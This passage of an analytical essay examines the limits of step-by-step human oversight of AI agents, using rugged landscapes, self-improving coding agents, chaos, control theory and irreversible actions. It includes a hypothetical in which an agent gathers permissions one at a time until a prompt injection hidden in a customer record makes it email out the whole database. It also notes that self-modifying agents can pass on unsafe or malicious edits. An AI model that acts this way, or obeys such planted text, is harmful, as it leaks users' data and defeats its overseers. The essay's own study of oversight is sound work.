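Whether she reaches 111 can depend on whether she sees all the alternatives or only one proposal. Starting with two programs on the new format, she has three possible improvements. Converting the last program raises the score to 1.0, while changing either of the others back raises it to 0.4. If she compares all three and takes the best, she reaches 111. If she approves whichever improvement the agent proposes first, she has a one-in-three chance of reaching 111 and otherwise ends up at 000. Over all eight starting points, comparing every option gets her to 111 from four, while approving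 the first improvement gets her there a quarter of the time on average.

She can also approve several changes as a bundle. If she considers up to two changes at once and takes the best result, she reaches 111 from every starting point except 000, where any two changes lower the score to 0.3. With bundles of three she can go straight from 000 to 111, which in terms of the effective horizon is a lookahead of three steps. But larger bundles give her more possibilities to consider. With 40 settings there are 40 single changes, 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. If a bundle fails, she also has to work out which of its changes caused the failure.

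Terry Jones and Stephanie Forrest proposed fitness-distance correlation in 1995 as one measure of how misleading a landscape is. It is the correlation between an option's score and the number of changes separating it from the best option. A value near −1 means that higher-scoring options are closer to the best one, so climbing leads toward it. A positive value means that climbing tends to lead away from it.

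In the three-program example, the correlation is a mildly encouraging −0.29 only because it includes 111, which has the highest score and a distance of zero. Among the other seven options it is +0.97, so almost everything the engineer could learn before reaching 111 would point her away from it. She could not have calculated either number in advance, since both require knowing which option is best.

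### Organisations and mazes

Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, used landscapes of this kind to study how companies change. Bisilkas, in a paper of the same title, repeated the basic simulation, which places 100 organisations at random on a landscape with ten binary attributes. Each organisation considers changing one attribute at a time and makes the change only if the new form scores higher. All 100 end up with the same form when K = 0, settle on a few forms when K = 1, and remain widely scattered when K = 5.

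Where an organisation ends up on a rugged landscape therefore depends on where it began, and Levinthal found that its form at founding has a lasting effect. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) write that local adaptation drives agents to the nearest peak, which may be very far from the best.

The simulation also lets organisations jump to a completely different form. This works well at first, but the chance that a random jump is an improvement equals the share of forms better than the present one, and that share shrinks with every success. From a typical peak on the most rugged ten-part landscape, about one jump in twelve would be an improvement. The simulated organisations compare scores before moving, so they never move to a worse form, whereas a real company may discover that a reorganisation was a mistake only after making it.

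These simulations show what follows if parts interact at random, but they do not measure how rugged any actual company or computer system is. Arend (2022) argues that NK modelling should complement more traditional research methods, not replace them.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested a more radical alternative in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In the ordinary version, the networks that brought the robot closest to the exit were the most likely to reproduce. In the other version, called novelty search, a network was more likely to reproduce if its robot finished somewhere that few earlier robots had, regardless of how close that was to the exit.

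In a moderately difficult maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials to find a solution, while the ordinary version needed 56,334. In a harder maze, where the passages that lead straight towards the exit are dead ends, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the ordinary version succeeded in 3. An overseer who approved every move towards the exit would have steered the robot into those dead ends.

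The result depends a good deal on the maze. A walled maze has a limited number of places where a robot can finish, so a search for new ones eventually reaches the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened part of the outer wall, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering outside, and novelty search lost most of its advantage. Someone who wants a working database can hardly approve changes just because they are new. But the experiment does show that a sensible measure of progress can be worse than none.

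### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A program that rewrites its own code searches a landscape of this kind, but each change also alters the program that proposes the next one. In *Goedel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. The proof covers all the consequences of a change, so the system would not be trapped by looking only at the next step. In practice nobody can produce these proofs for a realistic AI agent, and later systems test their changes instead.

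The most direct way to do this is to keep building on the best version so far. For example, SICA, the system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), keeps a record of earlier agents and their results, picks the one with the best combination of benchmark score, speed and cost, and has that agent look for an improvement and make it. An overseer who approves only improvements does something close to this.

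Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, expected such a search to get stuck at local optima. Their system, DGM, therefore keeps an archive of agents that includes weak ones. The language model inside the agents never changes. Only the code around it does, such as its editing tools and the procedure it follows. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores and fewer offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
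2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two agents in the best SWE-bench agent's line of descent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. An overseer who approved only improvements would have rejected the first and ended that line at round 4.

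She might have reached the same result another way, so runs with a different rule for picking parents are better evidence. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) collects the published results. A greedy version, which builds on the highest scorer, reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, about ten points below the full system. On a 50-task sample of Polyglot, it reached 30% against the full system's 38%, a difference of four tasks. A version that always built on its latest agent, good or bad, scored 23% on SWE-bench and 14% on Polyglot. Approving only improvements recovered most of the gain on both benchmarks, while approving everything in sequence recovered very little of it on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. One run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, and with such small samples a few points could be luck.

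### Scoring a lineage

DGM still favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. After each search, they found the best score among every agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself, and calculated how closely these scores matched the numbers each system had used to choose parents.

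| System | What it uses to choose parents | Correlation on SWE-bench | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | the agent's own results | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| DGM | the agent's own results | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| HGM | results of the whole lineage | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. An agent's own results are a weak guide to how good its best descendant becomes, accounting for about 8% to 20% of the variation.

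Wang and colleagues' own system, HGM, instead scores an agent together with all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade, by dividing the tests they passed by the tests they took. Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and every agent takes 20 tests. A passes 12 and its children pass 10 and 9, for a total of 31 out of 60, or 52%. B passes 9 and its children pass 12 and 14, for a total of 35 out of 60, or 58%. HGM would therefore tend to build on B, although A itself passed more tests than B.

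HGM chooses partly at random which agent produces the next child. For each agent, it draws a number from a probability distribution based on the lineage's passes and failures, then picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide when there have been few tests, so a lineage with little evidence against it is still chosen occasionally. HGM also limits how fast the tree grows by adding a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 55 agents after 800 tests.

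Wang and colleagues link this to the Q-value. If choosing an agent to build on counts as an action, its Q-value is the expected quality of the final agent the search produces. The lineage score roughly estimates a narrower quantity, the expected quality of the best agent among the chosen agent and its descendants.

Predicting an agent's best descendant from results that include that descendant risks circularity, so Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing it when they calculated HGM's correlations. Even so, HGM's advantage depends on the weighting. If every agent counts equally, HGM's correlation on SWE-bench is only slightly higher than SICA's, at 0.51 against 0.44. Its lead is larger on Polyglot, at 0.87 against 0.36 for DGM.

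The final scores were closer together. All three systems started at 40% on a 60-task version of SWE-bench. SICA reached 50%, DGM 53.3% and HGM 56.7%, so HGM solved two more tasks than DGM. HGM also needed less than half as much computing time as DGM, partly because it runs fewer tests on agents that look unpromising.

The source of the better prediction matters most to an overseer. Wang and colleagues got it by letting an agent produce descendants and examining those, not by finding a more revealing way to examine the agent when it first appears. This is possible in a sandbox, where a bad branch wastes only computing time. But an engineer who has to approve a change to the live system has no descendants to examine yet.

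### Systems from 2026

Several later systems kept the archive. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended DGM so that agents can also rewrite their own self-improvement procedure, and applied it to programming, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Without the archive, the agents made little or no progress. A project described in the University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) uses HGM's lineage score to avoid discarding edits whose benefits come later.

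*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept HGM's way of choosing parents but gave agents more to learn from. In HGM, an agent edits itself after studying one failed task. In the new system, it can compare its attempts at two different tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another lineage. With the same number of tests and edits, the new system raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, while HGM raised it to 77.9%. On SWE-bench, the new system raised the score from 68.3% to 78.3%, and HGM raised it to 73.3%.

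Better information about each step therefore helped a lot, at least on Polyglot. Liu and colleagues also prove that comparing attempts makes an edit more likely to fix a real fault, but their proof assumes a landscape without traps, where each piece of an agent's code is either right or wrong and correcting one never does harm. The three-program example breaks this assumption, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out much of the complexity of real agents.

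In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) tried to forecast the effect of a change before testing it. Their system asks a language model to predict how the altered agent will do on each task. If the predicted total is lower than the parent's score, the agent gets one chance to revise the change. The system then tests the result regardless of the forecast, and uses the forecast's errors to improve later ones.

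On Polyglot, the best score found so far, averaged over 40 rounds, was 0.306 with forecasts and 0.210 without. Much of this difference came from a larger budget for each round, and with equal budgets the advantage was 10.9%. On 166 new tasks, the agents improved by 13.25 percentage points with forecasts and 5.42 without. Xie and colleagues' forecasts are thus useful, but they cover only the next version of the agent. A change that lowers the score now but leads to a higher one three versions later would still trigger a request for revision. Xie and colleagues leave finding such sequences to future work.

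Researchers can also test directly whether an agent has become better at improving agents. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes experiments that give an earlier and a later improver the same starting material and compare what they produce. The results so far are mixed. In one system the later improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on two weaker models. In another, an AI-discovered improver finished at 0.780 and a human-designed one at 0.782, a result the experimenters called inconclusive.

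### Safe peaks and hidden hazards

All these results concern lost performance. The greedy version of DGM ended up with a worse coding agent, and the engineer at 000 keeps a system that gets four names in ten wrong, but neither has caused a disaster. MONA, a method that trains agents on approval of single steps, gives up some performance for safety.

If the engineer tests each change on a copy and rejects any that lowers the score, the system never becomes worse than it was at the start, however rugged the landscape. She does not have to forecast anything beyond the next test. Ruggedness therefore supports the claim that step-by-step oversight needs predictability if oversight has to find the best outcome, but ruggedness alone does not support it if oversight only has to avoid making things worse.

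The guarantee is only as reliable as the tests, though, and it no longer holds if she has to approve a change before seeing its effect. Ruggedness is then dangerous, because a small change can have a large effect. In the NK model, one change redraws K + 1 of the N contributions, so it can move the score by at most (K + 1)/N. With ten parts, a single mistake can lower the score by at most 0.1 on a smooth landscape (K = 0), but by up to 0.6 when K = 5. When K = 9, a mistake can lose the whole score, and nine safe changes in a row are no evidence about the tenth.

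Another danger is that the score may leave out something that matters. Suppose the agent asks first for permission to read customer records, then to send email, and then to run overnight with nobody watching. Each permission makes it more useful and raises its score, from 0.6 to 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.9. No two of the permissions are enough for a serious leak, because without the records it has nothing to leak, without email it can't send anything out, and during the day the engineer would notice. With all three, a malicious instruction hidden in one customer's record could make it email out the entire database overnight.

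The score in this example is smooth, so the engineer would never get stuck. The harm is rugged, because it appears only when the third permission is combined with the other two. She would have been safer on a rugged performance landscape, where she might have stopped at a local optimum after one permission. She would also do better to judge the whole set of permissions the agent would have, because the third looks as harmless as the first if she considers only what it adds.

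Agents that rewrite themselves can accumulate hazards in the same way. Zhang and colleagues warn in their DGM paper that if benchmarks miss properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify the problem over generations. They ran their agents in isolated environments and found no sign of harmful behaviour. Liu and colleagues add that a faulty or malicious edit can persist in an agent's descendants. In their experiments, a score also missed a milder problem, as an agent that HGM had improved on Polyglot scored 13.3% on the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro, below the original agent's 16.7%.

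The usual remedies for ruggedness make this kind of problem harder to catch. Crossing a valley means letting the agent get worse for a while, so the overseer can no longer treat every drop in the score as a reason to stop. DGM avoids much of the difficulty by exploring in a sandbox, where nobody depends on the weaker agents. Its archive also records which agent descended from which, so people can trace a bad edit to its origin. But someone still has to decide whether the final agent is fit to use, and by then it may contain dozens of edits.

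Staying at a local optimum is also safe only while the environment stays the same. Levinthal found that organisations whose parts depend closely on one another fail at high rates when their environment changes, and that their survival is strongly associated with successful reorganisation. Loosely connected organisations could adapt piece by piece. If the supplier of the old text format stops fixing its security flaws, the engineer can't stay at 000 indefinitely. She will have to approve either all three conversions at once or two steps in a row that make the system worse.

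## Chaotic dynamics and frequent correction

On a rugged landscape, a small change can do great damage, but the engineer sees the damage as soon as she tests the change. In a chaotic system, the effect of a small change is tiny at first and grows with every later step. She could approve a step that is off by one part in a million, and twenty steps later the error would outweigh everything else. Premise 4, that later steps cannot make up for a mistaken approval, looks most plausible in a system like this.

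A system is deterministic if its present state determines its next one. It is chaotic if it also stays within bounds, never settles into a repeating cycle, and drives nearly identical states apart at an exponential rate. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied such behaviour in simple equations for fluid motion and found that slightly different starting states could develop into considerably different ones. He didn't yet call it "chaos" (Science News, *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*).

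### The prediction horizon

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast two nearly identical states separate. If they start a distance δ₀ apart, then after t steps the distance is about

δ₀ · e^(λt),

as long as it is still small compared with the range of the whole system. A positive λ means that differences grow on average, and a negative λ means that they shrink.

Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ. Her forecast is useful until δ₀ · e^(λt) = Δ. Solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

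t ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀).

The standard example is the logistic map, x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)), which keeps x between 0 and 1. One step multiplies a small error by |4 − 8x|, which is nearly 4 when x is close to 0 or 1 and nearly zero when x is close to 0.5. The logarithm of this factor averages ln 2 over a typical run, so errors on average double at each step. An initial error of one millionth grows to about 0.1 after roughly 17 steps. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps, because 2^10 is about 1,000.

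For instance, runs that start at 0.3 and 0.300001 are 0.07 apart after 16 steps. Four steps later, one is at 0.94 and the other at 0.03.

Weather may be even harder to predict. In 1969 Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large storms. If so, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the forecast horizon stays finite however good the instruments become. He estimated this horizon at about an hour for clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

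### Limits that intelligence does not remove

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that these limits apply to any intelligence, however much computing power it has. Every instrument has finite precision, and quantum effects rule out perfect measurement. In a companion essay, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Heninger calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's disks. An error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks after 12 bounces.

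Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable. A typical run of the logistic map, for example, spends a third of its steps below 0.25. In more complicated systems, the statistics can change unpredictably or depend on where the system started.

Chaos therefore limits the agent as well as the overseer. In the logistic map, an agent that measures the system a thousand times more precisely than the engineer can predict ten steps further ahead, but it still can't predict the end of a forty-step task. The worry that a very capable AI will foresee consequences its overseer can't is more serious when the AI knows something she doesn't, as in the air conditioner case.

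Whether a limit on prediction is also a limit on success is less clear. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* called that inference a non sequitur, because Heninger's calculation concerns an idealised table with no player, and a player can use the flippers to redirect the ball whenever it comes back. Another commenter, replying to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, said that a sensible plan would not depend on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also accepts the limits on prediction but denies that they would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity.

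### Holding a chaotic system in place

Physicists have a precise version of the flipper argument. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system on a regular path. A chaotic system repeatedly passes close to such paths and drifts away. The operator waits until it comes near one, then nudges it back at every step.

In the logistic map, the simplest such path is the single point 0.75, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. Without correction, a small deviation e from this point becomes about −2e at the next step. If the operator can slightly change the factor 4, raising it by c adds about 0.19c to the next value of x, so choosing c ≈ 10.7e cancels most of the deviation.

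If x is 0.755, for example, the next value without a nudge is about 0.740, and the deviation from 0.75 has doubled. If the operator raises the factor from 4 to 4.053 for that one step, the next value is 0.7498, and the deviation has fallen to about a twentieth. If she may change the factor by no more than 0.1, she first has to wait until x comes within about 0.009 of 0.75, which happens roughly once in 70 steps. From then on, ever smaller nudges keep x near 0.75.

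She never has to forecast more than one step ahead. The sensitivity that makes long forecasts unreliable even helps her, because small nudges have large effects. Premise 4 is therefore false in general. Letting a deviation of 0.005 through at one step is a mistake, but she can correct it at the next.

Small nudges can hold the system only on a path it could already follow. They can't hold x at 0.6, because the map sends 0.6 to 0.96. The operator also has to know where the path is and how her adjustments affect the system.

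### The data-rate theorem

Control theorists have worked out how much information this kind of correction requires. Take a system whose deviation from a target doubles at every step unless somebody corrects it:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t).

Here x is the deviation and u is the correction. Suppose the person choosing u can't see x and has to rely on messages from a sensor. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and n bits can distinguish 2^n cases.

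1. At the start, she knows only that x lies between −1 and 1.
2. The sensor sends one bit, which tells her that x is positive, so x lies between 0 and 1.
3. The system doubles x, which would put it between 0 and 2. She subtracts 1, and x again lies between −1 and 1.

One bit per step therefore stops her uncertainty from growing but never brings x closer to the target. With two bits, she knows x to within a quarter of the original range, and after doubling and correction it lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so her uncertainty halves at every step. Bringing x to the target takes more than one bit per step on average.

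A larger system can deviate in several independent ways, each growing or shrinking by its own factor. These factors are the magnitudes of the system's eigenvalues, η. The data-rate theorem states that feedback can stabilise a linear system only if it supplies

R > Σ log₂|η| bits per step,

where the sum covers the eigenvalues with magnitude 1 or more. If one deviation doubles at each step, another grows by half and a third shrinks by half, the requirement is 1 + 0.58 + 0, or about 1.6 bits. Deviations that shrink by themselves cost nothing. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit the formula to Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter also proved a version for systems with several deviations.

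In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues extended the theorem to smooth nonlinear systems that start within a bounded region and must settle at a fixed target. The right-hand side of the formula corresponds to the factor by which the region of possible states expands in one step. The messages divide that region into parts, and the system can settle only if the division outpaces the expansion. Only the growth factors at the target count, so holding the logistic map at exactly 0.75, where deviations double each step, also takes more than one bit per step.

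### How often the overseer has to look

An approval or a refusal carries at most one bit. If deviations triple at each step, correcting them requires 1.58 bits per step. Even if the engineer judges every step, approvals and refusals alone can't supply that much, so she would also have to say how to change the action. One yes-or-no answer every ten steps supplies at most 0.1 bits per step, which is enough only for deviations that grow by less than about 7% per step.

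The theorem applies to the total feedback in the loop, however, and the agent supplies some of it by reading error messages and correcting itself. The engineer has to supply only the rest, especially information about what she wanted.

The engineer could in principle look less often and learn more each time. Nair and colleagues' proof uses such a scheme, sending one detailed message at the start of each block of steps and nothing more until the next block. But their system has no random disturbances. Suppose a disturbance of up to 0.001 enters the doubling system at each step. Even if the engineer has just brought x to exactly zero, new errors build up before she looks again.

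| Steps between looks | Growth of an existing error | Bits needed per look | Largest error from new disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | more than 1 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 8-fold | more than 3 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 32-fold | more than 5 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | more than 10 | 1.023 |

Suppose also that the strongest correction available at any step is 1. Once x is above 1, doubling adds more than she can subtract, so she can no longer bring it back. If she looks every ten steps, the disturbances can push x past that point even if she observes it perfectly each time. If she looks every nine steps, x is at most 0.511 when she looks, and she can still correct it.

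The prediction horizon gives nearly the same answer. If an initial error of 0.001 doubles at each step and the tolerated error is 1, the horizon is log₂(1,000), or just under ten steps. The engineer therefore needs a horizon that extends to her next chance to correct the system, not to the end of the task.

In this respect, instability is a reason to oversee in small steps. If the agent bundles ten actions into one proposal, an error can grow a thousandfold before anyone can respond. The advice for rugged landscapes was the opposite, because larger bundles let the engineer cross a valley. If a system is both rugged and unstable, she may need bundles so large that she can't correct errors in time.

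Even an attentive overseer may be too slow to judge each small step. Suppose an overloaded server drops requests, customers' browsers resend them, and the overload doubles every minute. If the engineer needs five minutes to understand the situation, the overload will be 32 times as large when she acts. The company would do better to let an automatic controller turn away traffic within seconds and have her judge the controller's settings instead of the individual steps, at least for that part of the work.

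Good correction can also make early signals useless for predicting how a run will end. If the overseer removes nearly all of the deviation at each check, its size at step 3 barely predicts the final result. A monitor that used this signal might have an AUROC close to 0.5 even though oversight was working well.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the sensor observes the full state of the system. In the migration, the engineer's tests contained no accented letters, so they could not have revealed the damage from the text setting even if she had run them every second.

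The theorem also assumes a known model. Suppose she knows that x is exactly 1 but knows the growth factor only to be between 1.9 and 2.1. The next value is uncertain by 0.2 even after a perfect measurement. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) extends the theorem to such cases. For noisy channels, *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that stabilization depends on the reliability of the messages as well as their rate. A wrong message from the sensor causes an error that grows like any other until a later message reveals it.

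The overseer also has to know the target. An engineer who is wrong about how the finished database should look can steer the agent precisely to the wrong result.

Finally, the controls must be able to bring the system close to its target. Nair and colleagues assume that some sequence of corrections can do this from any permitted starting state. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that for nonlinear systems, holding a state near a target and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. A guarantee for small deviations may therefore not cover large ones, and later corrections cannot undo an irreversible step.

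### Hurricane forecasts

According to Heninger and Johnson, detailed weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. Forecasters therefore restart their simulations from new observations, so that old errors do not keep growing.

AI has recently extended how far ahead hurricanes can be usefully forecast. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. DeepMind's model predicted that Hurricane Isaias could form a week before the storm developed. According to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), conventional models at first predicted that the storm would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle.

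Some of the error in the older forecasts evidently came from the models rather than from chaos. An overseer should likewise hesitate to call a system inherently unpredictable just because her present methods fail to predict it. Still, the average gain was only one day, and Isaias is a single storm.

Storm forecasts still carry considerable uncertainty. DeepMind's model can generate 1,000 possible scenarios for each storm. Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center told AFP that the path or strength a single model predicts can "wildly flip" from one forecast to the next. The centre's specialists decide which models suit a given storm, blend them and examine live data from aircraft and satellites.

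People can't steer a hurricane, but they can correct their response to it, and for that they need a forecast only as far ahead as the response takes. If a town needs two days to evacuate, its officials can leave the decision open until two days before a storm would arrive, so they need a good two-day forecast but not one made months ahead.

### Divergence between agents' runs

The agent, as well as its environment, can be a source of sensitivity. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Two runs of the same agent on the same task usually began to differ within the first 1% of their text. One agent's runs typically diverged at the fifth token with its usual settings. At temperature 0, where the model is supposed to always choose the most probable token, they typically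 diverged at around the 56th.

Runs of a language model can differ at temperature 0 because the way computers round numbers depends on details such as how a server groups requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, with a common 16-bit number format, over 90% of one model's answers to mathematics problems diverged across hardware and software configurations. With a 32-bit format, 2.2% did.

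Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs that were identical for 93 tokens. One then continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other with a plan to check the source code more generally. The first searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. The different wording of the plans may have caused the different outcomes, but later choices also varied between the runs, so one pair can't establish that it did.

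Runs that produce different text can still have the same outcome. The strongest model in the study solved 76.2% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 49.1% all five times. This means all five runs had the same result on about 73% of tasks, which the model either always solved or never solved. This is likely in part because an agent can read an error message and try again, which brings runs with different wording back to the same result. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which ten runs of an agent produced only 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions on average, though less consistent agents failed more often.

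### Whether the divergence is chaos

By the definition above, an agent that samples its words at random is not chaotic, because its present state does not determine its next one. Models that run deterministically fit the definition better. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt and let a small language model continue each version at temperature 0. In about 90% of pairs, the two texts were identical for a while, and the distance between the model's internal states sometimes shrank. Then the model chose a different token in one run, and the two runs abruptly diverged.

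Jaca and colleagues regard this as a signature of chaos, but exponential curves fitted the jumps poorly, and they could not obtain a robust overall Lyapunov exponent. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, also refer to chaotic behaviour, but they found a stable regime in which small enough changes vanish and leave the output constant. In a strictly chaotic system, even the smallest initial differences grow. Ordinary text generation is therefore sensitive to small changes, but nobody has shown that it is chaotic in the strict sense.

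The best evidence for chaos comes from an unusual setup in Jones (2026), *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, where models read back a weighted average of all their possible next tokens instead of a single chosen token. This turns the model into a smooth map, and under some settings its Lyapunov exponent over long runs was positive. When Jones changed only how the computer grouped the calculations, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. Jones notes that ordinary generation, in which the text keeps growing, is a different system.

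Groups of models can also amplify small differences. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five AI agents discuss policy questions for 20 rounds. Exact reruns on their own machine were identical, but harmless rewording of the question often changed the final recommendation. They also ran committees repeatedly on commercial services and measured how fast the average preferences diverged between runs. On one health-policy question, the rates ranged from 0.022 to 0.095 per round, so differences doubled every 7 to 31 rounds. They present these rates as practical measures of instability and do not claim to have proved chaos.

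Such doubling times leave an overseer several rounds to act. Showing agents only 3 earlier arguments instead of 15 also made the committees easier to stabilise, slowing the separation in all four scenarios tested.

An overseer may not have to watch every token equally closely. In a follow-up experiment, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), Shimao and Khern-am-nuai disturbed a model's internal state at chosen points in a committee's discussion. The text changed soon afterwards in 11.8% of trials where the two most probable tokens were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 trials where one token was clearly ahead. The gap between the two leading tokens is a local signal of where a run might split, but a poor guide to which splits matter. Of 15 changed texts that the researchers followed to the end, only three led to a different decision.

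Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, trained a measure that estimates, at each turn, how much two future runs from the same state will contradict each other in meaning. *AgentDiff* (2026) found that rewriting a task's content caused deeper divergence than changing its presentation, which suggests that meaning is the right thing to track.

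Checks before each action can also make repeated runs more alike. A review in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) describes an experiment in which software checked the form of an agent's plan before the agent could use any tool. Combined with other constraints, this check made most of the tested agents fully reproducible, while the other constraints alone had mixed effects. But a reproducible agent can still be wrong, since a migration agent that passes such a check could choose the same faulty text setting on every run.

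## Irreversible steps and harm that appears late

The operator who nudges a chaotic system back onto its path relies on its deviations being reversible. Deleting a database or sending an email may be irreversible. Premise 4 is true for such steps, because nothing done later can repair the harm from a mistaken approval.

A step is reversible if some sequence of available actions would restore everything that matters, at a cost the company would accept. A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions leads to a good outcome, although the agent may keep working for a long time. Irreversible steps don't always lead to dead ends. For example, an invoice can't be unsent, but sending a correct one does no harm.

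### Detection delay and recovery window

The detection delay is the time between a mistake and its first visible sign. The recovery window is the time after the mistake during which someone can still undo it. Correction works if the detection delay, plus the time to find the cause and repair the damage, is shorter than the recovery window.

Suppose the agent chooses the faulty text setting at 9 a.m. on Monday and is due to delete the old database at 5 p.m. on Friday. The recovery window is 104 hours. At 10 a.m. on Wednesday, a customer named Zoë complains that her name has turned into gibberish, so the delay is 49 hours. The engineer needs six hours to find the setting, correct it and copy the names again. She finishes 55 hours after the mistake and 49 hours before the deletion.

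Suppose nobody complains, and the first sign of the mistake is a batch of invoices sent three weeks (504 hours) later. By then the old database has been gone for 400 hours, so there is nothing left to copy the names from.

At step 9 the engineer knew no more in the first case than in the second. She approved the same setting after the same passing tests, and her approval forecast nothing about the outcome either time. If she had kept the old database for another 30 days, the window would have been 34 days and she could have repaired the names in both cases. (In the second she would also have had to merge three weeks of customers' own edits, which takes more than six hours.)

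In the example of the forty approvals, about 5% of the steps the engineer approved were harmful, and only 14% of runs had no harmful steps. If nine in ten of those harmful steps come to light in time for her to repair them, about 82% of runs end well, even though she judges each proposal no better than before. The mistake doesn't have to be visible when she approves the step, but something still has to reveal it while she can repair it.

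### A dead end that looks like progress

In some environments the recovery window is zero. One example is Checkers Jumping, a puzzle that *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used to test language models. Red pieces start at the left of a row and blue pieces at the right, with one empty cell between them, and the two colours have to swap places. Red pieces move only right and blue pieces only left. A piece can move into the empty cell by sliding from the cell next to it or by jumping over one piece of the other colour.

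With two pieces a side, the solution takes eight moves and advances the pieces twelve cells in total. An overseer might therefore measure progress by counting the cells advanced so far. The table shows two games that differ from the third move onwards, with a dot marking the empty cell.

| Move | Game A | Cells advanced | Game B | Cells advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | RR·BB | 0 | RR·BB | 0 |
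| 1 | R·RBB | 1 | R·RBB | 1 |
| 2 | RBR·B | 3 | RBR·B | 3 |
| 3 | RBRB· | 4 | RB·RB | 4 |
| 4 | RB·BR | 6 | ·BRRB | 6 |
| 5 | ·BRBR | 8 | B·RRB | 7 |

Game A reaches the solution three moves later. Game B has no legal move left after move 5, with seven of the twelve cells completed. Its mistake was move 3, because both ways of continuing from there lead to a blocked board. But the progress score rose with every move in both games and was identical until move 5.

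An overseer can do much better without looking further ahead. In Game B, move 3 leaves the empty cell with a blue piece on its left and a red piece on its right, neither of which has joined a finished block at its own end of the row. Any position with this pattern is lost. Pushkin and Abbé list this pattern and two others in their instructions to the models, and explain that a player who avoids all three will solve the puzzle. The dead end is therefore easy to predict from the board if the overseer knows which feature to check.

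### The deleted course platform

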